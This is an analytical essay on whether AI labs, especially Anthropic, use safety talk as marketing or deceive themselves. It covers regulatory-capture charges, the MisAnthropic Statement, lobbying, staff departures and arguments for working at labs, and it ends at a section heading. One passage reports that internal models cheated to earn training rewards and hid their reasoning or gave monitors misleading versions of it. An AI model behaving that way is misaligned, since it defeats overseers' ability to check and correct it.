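A lab can overrate its safety work in all these ways even if everyone who works there is honest. Many critics accuse labs more bluntly of talking about safety because it is good for business. Some argue that when a company warns that its technology could end the world, it also makes that technology sound powerful. Others object when a company presents itself as the one people can trust to build it. These accusations need separate answers, because a company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still mislead people about how safe its own work is.

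### Warnings as marketing

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger of AI. One is that the warnings are hype, meant to suggest that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a customer's business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. The most popular is that companies want regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. If AI seems too dangerous for most companies to build, governments might let only a few large ones build it.

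AI ethics researchers have argued for years that a focus on hypothetical dangers distracts from present ones. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this criticism of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying that it overlooked harms such as the exploitation of workers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly says that Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy, at the expense of everyday problems such as chatbot errors, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. According to cybersecurity researchers, criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

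Khlaaf may be right about Anthropic's priorities, but there is little sign that talk of extinction makes the public forget other harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), Merchant denies that AI will exterminate anyone, but thinks the fear that it will may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. The experiments did not study legislators or safety teams, whose time to work on different problems is more limited than the public's capacity to worry about them.

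In October 2025, the investor David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators and harm startups (Cryptopolitan, *Anthropic CEO refutes 'inaccurate claims' from Trump's AI czar David Sacks*, 2025). Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company was simply being honest about risks and benefits. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had backed, supports Amodei on startups, because its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

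Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, gives Sacks a better example. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict these models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Restrictions would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, but they would also protect Google and OpenAI, which both signed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a company that cared only about safety might also have refused. Anthropic's refusal is therefore poor evidence of either self-interest or conviction.

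### Whether the companies invented the danger

Alexander thinks all these stories are clearly false. He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, citing Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

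These figures are close to those from a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace's team ran in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The median answer was 5 per cent on two wordings and 10 per cent on the third. Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, so the sample may not be typical. Most of Alexander's respondents were academics, but his figures do not compare them with company staff, so the figures are better evidence that concern is widespread outside the labs than that it is equal inside and outside them.

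Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the dangers of AI. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which has been true of Hinton only since 2023, when he left Google after ten years. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, LeCun would have more reason to issue them than Hinton or Bengio.

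Some employees have risked or given up money so that they could criticize their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and said that the company was "gambling with our lives".

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders who issue these warnings held the same views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped organizations working on AI could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually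 work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Finally, Alexander says that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The State of AI, a website, makes a similar point about the suspicion that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote Anthropic's share offering. It says that the banks selling a company's shares do not want its own researchers saying it has no plan for safety, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such stories.

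Warnings also help a company's opponents. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence, as DMNews reports in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Sanders argued that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. An executive who invented the danger to impress customers would also be giving arguments to people who want to ban the product.

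Sanders treats the warnings as admissions, while people who accuse the labs of hype treat them as advertising. A critic who makes both arguments has to explain which warnings were sincere.

Anthropic's warnings did not frighten investors away. According to DMNews, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 per cent higher on the first day of trading. CBS News called the IPO a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This weakens the claim that talking about catastrophe is bad for business, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

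A sincere warning can also be profitable without anyone planning it. If researchers prefer to work for founders who worry about AI, those founders will hire better staff and their companies will grow faster. Their reputation for caution would then have helped them succeed, even if they had never thought of it as marketing. Alexander presents strong evidence against the theory that labs made up the danger, but this evidence does not show that they gain nothing from talking about it.

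### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Alexander's defence of the warnings, published a month earlier, leaves most of this accusation unanswered, because the accusation is mainly about how Anthropic reassures people.

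In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) names the Center for AI Safety as the organizer. The Center wrote in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. It is also the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. The campaign therefore came from people who share his fears about AI but have no confidence in his company.

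The Center made three accusations:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable ones, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its promises to pause whatever its rivals did.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The accusation about investors describes an uncomfortable position, but not necessarily a dishonest one, because something can be both dangerous and profitable. Anthropic tells buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, says the company has also boasted to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". Securities law requires companies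 to disclose risks, and lawyers tend to list every one they can think of, so the warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. How the company acts when self-improvement becomes dangerous will be better evidence.

The accusation about lobbying is better documented. On 16 October *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous model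 harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices. It did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's proposals for slowing down were too new. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that lawmakers naturally take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. Within days, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company would change the draft.

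In December Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a complete bill, and that its language on overriding state laws was too broad. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), translated his post, in which he denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. The episode supports the charge that Anthropic looked after its own interests, but it does not fit Sacks's version, in which the company wants rules harsh enough to crush startups.

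### Who signed, and why they could agree

The more than 90 signatories include people who usually oppose one another. Nate Soares believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include researchers who study AI's present harms, advocates of open-weight models, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed that a single lab try pausing.

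The wording helped make this possible, because the signatories describe what Anthropic warns of without endorsing the warning. The psychologist Steven Pinker could therefore sign two months after arguing, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

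The statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" is just as flexible. A supporter of open-weight models can take it to mean rules that are too hard on small developers, and a campaigner for a pause can take it to mean rules that are too easy on Anthropic. The number of famous names therefore adds little support to any one accusation. Agreement among people with different assumptions is usually good evidence when they reach the same conclusion, but here they may agree on the sentence and disagree about what Anthropic did wrong.

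Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar. These interests don't make the accusations false, and most of the academics who signed have no obvious financial stake.

A fair objection is that the signatories single out one lab for behaviour that others share. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both struggling to balance safety research and public messaging about safety against developing new models before their share offerings. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the statement, defends the focus on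 Anthropic in *Anthropic delenda est*. Elmore thinks the company causes a harm that its rivals do not, by spreading the idea that superintelligence is safe as long as Anthropic builds it.

Her argument holds only if people believe Anthropic's reassurances and relax because of them. If the lab that talks most about danger also gets the most criticism for building advanced AI, other labs may decide it is safer not to discuss danger. Critics can reduce this risk by objecting to particular claims, such as a promise the company has withdrawn, rather than to its talking about safety at all.

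"Not a safe AI company" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic might cause a catastrophe, which Amodei himself acknowledges, or that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals. The signatories would need a comparison to support the second claim, but their three accusations concern Anthropic alone. The company claims only comparative safety. In September, a spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

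Amodei made a broader claim on the morning the shares began trading. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he said an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, whatever the business or political pressure. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise more easily than they can verify how much it cares about safety.

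### A company that convinces itself

Hendrycks described the danger differently from the statement he had signed, saying that the coalition recognized the risk of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The accusation of branding is about the image a company presents to others, so a gap between what its leaders say in public and in private would be evidence for it. A company that has convinced itself might show no such gap, because its leaders would believe what they say in public.

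This is much closer to moral corruption in Gardiner's sense, and evidence of sincerity does not answer it. Alexander shows that Amodei feared superintelligence long before he could profit from it. But the belief that most needs checking, that Anthropic should help to build it, does not have the same history. In 2017 Amodei hoped that labs would cooperate, and four years later he and his colleagues founded a new competitor. Brockman's questions to Hedley suggest that cooperation may have looked hopeless from inside OpenAI, which would be a good reason for the change. But the change also gave Amodei a company of his own, and his early warnings cannot show whether that mattered more than the poor prospects for cooperation.

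The independent experts are good evidence that a reasonable person can fear AI without being paid to. But several of those who fear it most, including Soares and Tegmark, reject Anthropic's answer to the danger, so their agreement with Amodei about the risk does not support his conclusion about what to do.

People who suspect they might be deceiving themselves should want someone else to have the power to stop them. By that standard, Anthropic's record in late 2026 is mixed. The bill it circulated in the autumn would have let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wrote on 30 November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A week later he promised to support compulsory testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees,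 and waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement. According to 凤凰网, he also said that regulation should allow companies to delay or prevent the release of a model that might pose a major safety risk. If Congress takes up such a bill in 2027, Anthropic's lobbying on the details will show how much outside control it is willing to accept.

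## Sincere people, self-deception and work inside the labs

People can persuade themselves that their company's success is good for the world without anyone lying. Shaya Zarkesh thinks this has happened at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thinks Anthropic began from a sincere premise, that it selects altruistic staff, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he does not accuse anyone of greed in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026).

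This is close to what Gardiner calls moral corruption, in which rich polluters distort moral arguments to protect their comfort, except that the people Zarkesh describes are protecting their belief that they are doing good.

### Why a careful lab may need careless rivals

Zarkesh's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People at Anthropic believe that it is more likely than its competitors to do good with advanced AI.
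2. If they are right, keeping Anthropic ahead is good for the world as well as for the company.
3. Any precaution that might cost Anthropic its lead then seems to have a moral price, so compromising on safety becomes easier to justify.
4. The case for staying ahead depends on distrusting whoever would lead instead.
5. So evidence that competitors are becoming more careful weakens the case for Anthropic's own work.
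6. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think that their work does harm, so they have a motive to discount that evidence.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and later decided that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. He also lists safety policies that he thinks gave way to competition. Each change may have had good reasons, but each also let the company do more.

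The inequality for total risk implies that a careful lab can lose the safety case for its existence when its rivals become safer, which makes good news about them awkward for the lab. Suppose the lab's own system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the lab has a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence first, and its presence hurries its rivals enough to add one percentage point to their risk. If the rivals' risk would otherwise have been 20 per cent, the lab lowers the total from 20 to about 17 per cent. If it would have been 12 per cent, the total is 12 per cent with or without the lab. In the second case the world is safer and the lab is just as careful, but its existence no longer reduces the risk.

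Anthropic's staff do have one reason to welcome news that a rival has become more careful. On the race-to-the-top theory, the rival may be following Anthropic's example, and Amodei tells stories of this kind with some pride. But Anthropic would be less necessary if people could trust a rival to lead. If Zarkesh's argument is right, staff will therefore notice that a rival has copied a safety practice, which makes Anthropic look successful, more readily than they notice that a rival is trustworthy.

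His main example is OpenAI's publication, on 22 November, of figures showing how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Labs guard these figures because they show how fast a company is improving. OpenAI proposed them as a basis for pacing the whole industry. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he complained that Amodei had dismissed it in one sentence of an essay.

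One curt sentence is weak evidence of bias. Zarkesh himself says the figures are only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may expect limits based on them to suit its own position. Amodei may have been unimpressed for the same reasons. Zarkesh would reply that people can raise reasonable objections to almost any way of pacing AI, and that Anthropic may be unable to tell its reasonable objections from its competitive ones. That worry is fair but applies equally to OpenAI.

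Distrust can also be accurate. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some also say that Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has a history, though he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman.

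More recent events at OpenAI could support either view. In 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, who wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to its oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They also wrote that open disagreement had been an integral part of working at OpenAI until then, and that 394 of its employees had signed a petition for pacing AI development. An Anthropic employee who remembers only the firings is reasoning as Zarkesh predicts, as is one who moves to OpenAI and then remembers only the petition.

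Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises it for letting outside evaluators work within the company, delaying its next big training run, and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. He still finds its overall effect hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it helped Chinese developers, who train their own models on the output of Anthropic's, and that its hawkish view of China and its competitors made cooperation harder.

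Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, citing Business Insider. No Anthropic employee appears to have answered it publicly by early December.

Zarkesh says he did not fully recognize his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic from late 2022 to early 2023, describes how this can feel in more detail in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). Within weeks of joining, he thought the company's alignment research did not make sense. But his colleagues were brilliant and the company's leaders responded well to criticism, so he suppressed his doubts. By December a friend could see that he was unhappy. He could not win any of the arguments, and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

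Losing an argument to clever people who have rehearsed it many times is weak evidence of who is right. But someone with a mistaken hunch would have the same experience, and Vendrov knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. He was writing from memory about a junior job at a company of about forty people, and he warned that he remembers the emotional moments best. His account shows how a workplace can wear down a doubt without anyone suppressing it, but not whether the doubt was correct.

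### What other leavers and doubters objected to

Few people who have left frontier labs over safety say their colleagues deceived themselves. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He describes people who see their situation clearly and feel trapped between continuing, which may make them part of enormous harm, and stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place. He says many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. Evan Hubinger, his manager, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, and had worried about this for years before there was money in it.

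Benton objects to the race and to the lack of outside checks. A company could lose control of its AI without the public finding out, and he doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He wants companies to report incidents and the pace of their progress, and to accept independent assessment. He was about to join METR, the independent testing group, to work on this. He also says that companies that agreed to slow down together would risk prosecution under antitrust law, an obstacle that would remain even if people at the labs understood their own motives.

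Jacob Coxon, who had built capabilities himself during three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was blunter. In his resignation note, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Revkin, 2026). He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 9 September 2026). This is a charge of recklessness under pressure. Such recklessness can come from self-deception, but people can also cut corners knowingly.

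Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", apart from hints of internal tension. It is weak evidence for any particular charge.

Earlier departures from OpenAI involved complaints about priorities, trust and openness. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025. American Bazaar reported that he was frustrated that the company had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Leike went on to do more safety work at Anthropic, which complicates any general case against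 doing such work at labs.

Some people with doubts have stayed. On 24 November Axios published another *Scoop* by Mills (2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests these models had been difficult or impossible to control. They had become better at cheating to earn training rewards, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

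Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The report is some evidence against the "hive mind" that Zarkesh remembers at Anthropic, since people there evidently disagree about basic questions. But the sources were anonymous and chose to come forward, so we can't tell from the report how common their views are.

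Being trapped and being deceived have different remedies. If staff at Anthropic distrust OpenAI too much, Zarkesh's advice to talk to people at other companies might help. If they understand the danger but stay in the race because nobody else will stop, talking will help only if it leads to an agreement that the companies can lawfully make and verify. Zarkesh thinks the two problems make each other worse, because labs that expect the worst of one another will not try to reach an agreement.

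### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the fullest defence of taking a safety job at a frontier lab. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, though he was not confident, and his post about the decision answers a series of objections.

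One argument is that nobody should work at frontier labs because they do more harm than good. Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. It can study the most capable models, share alarming findings and set industry norms, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. In his footnotes he adds that this exercise can mislead people who forget to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company to do good at a crippling commercial cost.

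He then says that his decision does not depend on being right about Anthropic. An employee usually strengthens whatever the institution does, good or bad, but some people can do good inside a harmful one, as a doctor might in a brutal prison. He thinks acquaintances at institutions worse than Anthropic are right to work there. To his credit, he allows other people the same excuse, but it is very broad. Safety researchers at almost any lab could use it, and it gives them little help in deciding which labs to avoid.

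Another objection is that people who want capability restraint should work for it from outside, because the labs have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith thinks restraint is extremely important, but he argues that a pause would mainly buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also argues that labs can promote restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. Benton agrees about the danger but thinks outsiders currently see too little. They disagree partly about how much a company will reveal when the information might lead governments to stop it.

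A commenter on Carlsmith's post said that he had ignored the obvious alternative of campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith had written that much of his uncertainty concerned whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on this. He was entitled to keep it private, but the omission leaves a gap in his argument. A safety job at a lab might do some good and still be the wrong choice for someone who could do much more good in government or at an independent evaluator.

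Carlsmith largely concedes the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. Concentrating them in one company can encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and leave the field highly vulnerable if Anthropic goes wrong. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet", because his particular work fits best there.

He takes the danger to his own judgement more seriously. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that it would have to approve only what he wrote about his work there, and he said that if the job stopped him from writing freely about AI, that would be a strong reason to leave. He had already published his main views, so readers can compare them with what he says later, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company. But he would not promise that his views would never move closer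 to his colleagues' views, since they might persuade him with good arguments. That is reasonable, but learning from colleagues can feel the same as absorbing their biases, as Zarkesh discovered.

Carlsmith planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He noted that he already owned shares in other AI companies, so staying away would not have made him financially neutral. The temptation has grown since he wrote. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* that Anthropic's share offering made hundreds of people millionaires.

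Promises to give money away reduce this problem less than they seem to. When Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and told him that every co-founder had done so. A pledge like this makes greed a less plausible motive, but people who expect their shares to pay for malaria nets or AI safety research still have a reason to want the share price to rise. Because that reason is altruistic, they may find it harder to distrust than a selfish one.

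Carlsmith's last worry is that outsiders will take his choice as a sign that Anthropic is safe. He wrote the post partly to prevent this. He feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but he worries about misalignment more than most people there seem to, and suspects that he would push harder for regulation. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and says everyone who joins Anthropic should face the possibility that the company will help cause this.

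Carlsmith also believes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as hoping the problem turns out to be easy, or having AI systems solve it under great time pressure, when people may be unable to check the work. He thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify this risk, and that the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else would otherwise build it. Amodei, the head of the company Carlsmith joined, also appeals to the benefits, so Carlsmith's position is narrower.

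Much then depends on what other developers would do. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that Anthropic should act as it wants every lab to act, and stop building advanced AI. He replies that some competitors say they would continue whatever others did, so Anthropic's example would not influence them. He still thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

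### Karnofsky and the cheap precautions

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is more certain that rivals would not stop. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he found it "really weird" to describe AI as a race that everyone secretly wants to leave. He said too many developers either do not believe in the dangers or do not care. He thought these developers would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, and would find it easier to win and recruit. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected that progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

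Karnofsky has been open about his large financial stake in Anthropic, which comes from his marriage to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. He says that nobody would see him as neutral no matter where he worked. That was one of his reasons for working at Anthropic, since neutrality is much of what a nonprofit has to offer.

Karnofsky's positive case is that a competitive lab can invent precautions cheap enough for others to copy. He compares this with the cage-free egg campaigns, in which Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to sell only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed because the protests were embarrassing and the change was affordable. Karnofsky thought perhaps half or more had kept their promises, and he called the campaigns probably the foundation's most successful programme. Laws might have achieved more, but companies were far easier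 to influence. He wants people to improve a bad situation even if they cannot fix it.

The comparison is a better argument for pressuring companies than for owning one. The campaigners could ask for cage-free farming without becoming leading egg producers because farmers already knew how to do it, whereas researchers still have to invent many AI precautions and may need a frontier model to test them. A closer parallel to Anthropic would be an egg company that developed a cheap cage-free barn and sold far more eggs as a result. Whether hens were better off would depend partly on how the company's growth affected the rest of the industry.

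Precautions that are easy to adopt will also be enough only if the problem is fairly manageable. Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity stays reckless, so he has reason to think small improvements could matter a great deal. But he does not think they can make the risk low. He says that would require governments to end the race by making everyone follow the same rules.

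His account of the other developers needs updating after 2026. Fortune reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and wanted both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. According to Mills, Altman publicly praised Pachocki's later proposal for industry-wide limits. These statements may prove empty, and other companies or governments may still refuse to slow down. But they should make someone with Karnofsky's view less sure of it. If Zarkesh is right, people at Anthropic will find this especially hard to accept.

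### Whether candour counts against self-deception

Carlsmith's post puzzled some readers. One wrote that it read as a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to take a job he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were. More readers voted against the accusation than for it, though the forum's readers tend to know and like his work.

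Carlsmith's candour is some evidence that he wasn't deceiving himself. People who deceive themselves usually avoid the facts that would embarrass them, and he published those facts under his own name just before starting the job. He could have written a much shorter post if he had wanted only a comfortable excuse, but he told readers more about the case against his employer than most of its critics had.

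But Carlsmith had been writing about these dangers for years, so admitting them again was easy. If he wanted to believe anything, it was that taking this job was right. A person can describe a danger honestly and still be biased about what it permits them to do. Describing it may even strengthen the bias, if the writer feels that having faced the facts, he can trust his own decision. The experiments on moral licensing give little reason to think this happens often, and nothing in the post shows that it happened to him.

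A better sign is whether an admission changes what someone does. Two people might both say their company has a 10 per cent chance of helping to destroy humanity. One argues against a dangerous training run, accepts less money to keep the freedom to leave, and can say what would make them resign. The other does the same work, on the same terms, as a colleague who thinks the risk is one in a million, so their estimate seems to have no effect on their behaviour.

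Carlsmith did some of this in advance, by agreeing on what he could publish and naming a restriction that would make him consider leaving. His other conditions are vaguer. He says he would admit it and leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, but he would be relying on the same judgement he worries about. He does not say how anyone would know when Anthropic should drop out. One commenter asked him for those conditions, and a clear answer would be better evidence that he was not rationalizing than further admissions of danger.

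In February 2026, about three months after Carlsmith joined, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. He had already written that such voluntary policies were a limited protection, because companies could revise them. What safety staff said internally about the change, and whether they altered any plans because of it, would be better evidence of their independence than a statement they wrote before they had shares or colleagues to lose. Outsiders can see little of this, which is one reason to want employees to be free to speak publicly.

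The same test applies to people who leave. Zarkesh calls for trust between the labs, and should be able to say what OpenAI could do to make him withdraw it. Benton thinks outside checks could change companies' behaviour. If companies accept METR's visits but ignore its findings, he should be willing to conclude that METR has become a form of reassurance.

### Both groups chose their position

Asking people who have worked at a lab can't settle whether it does more good than harm, because their answers to that question influenced whether they stayed. Suppose 1,000 people work at a lab, and everyone who decides that it does more harm than good resigns. Perhaps 50 would resign if the lab were beneficial, and 200 if it were harmful. The number of resignations would differ, but in both cases interviews would find that everyone still at the lab approved of it and everyone who had resigned did not.

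Actual departure numbers are hard to interpret. Zarkesh says that not many people leave Anthropic. Perhaps they stay because the company is doing good, but they may also be waiting for shares or have few other places to do the work they care about. Hiring also affects who is there to begin with, since people who think frontier labs are indefensible seldom apply to one. Vendrov remembers an awkward pause at a lunch after someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk, and a teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool.

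People who leave also have a decision to defend. Zarkesh says the reservations that led him to resign have grown stronger through hundreds of conversations since. That may be because he was right, but he gave up a job he was proud of and would find it painful to learn that he could have done more good by staying, just as his former colleagues would find it painful to learn the opposite. Coxon's decision to give up his equity is strong evidence that he is sincere, but many people have made large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

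The most useful testimony comes from people whose views do not fit their position. The employees who told Axios that executives had lost touch with the risks still had jobs to protect. Zarkesh, who has a strong reason to justify leaving, lists sacrifices that Anthropic made and admits that he judged Altman too harshly. Carlsmith joined Anthropic and says that nobody has an adequate plan. Their admissions have more in common than their conclusions, and even those who think a careful lab should stay in the race describe a situation that no careful person would have chosen.

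## Whether safety commitments held when they became costly

AI companies have made written safety promises that anyone can compare with what the companies did later, whereas what people at the labs say about their own motives is hard to check. If a company adopted a safety rule mainly because the rule made building advanced AI look acceptable, it will probably relax the rule once keeping it would mean building less. Keeping a rule is therefore good evidence of commitment only if the company had to give up a lot to do so. It is harder to interpret a company's decision to change a rule, because honest people also drop rules that turn out not to work.

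### The promise to pause

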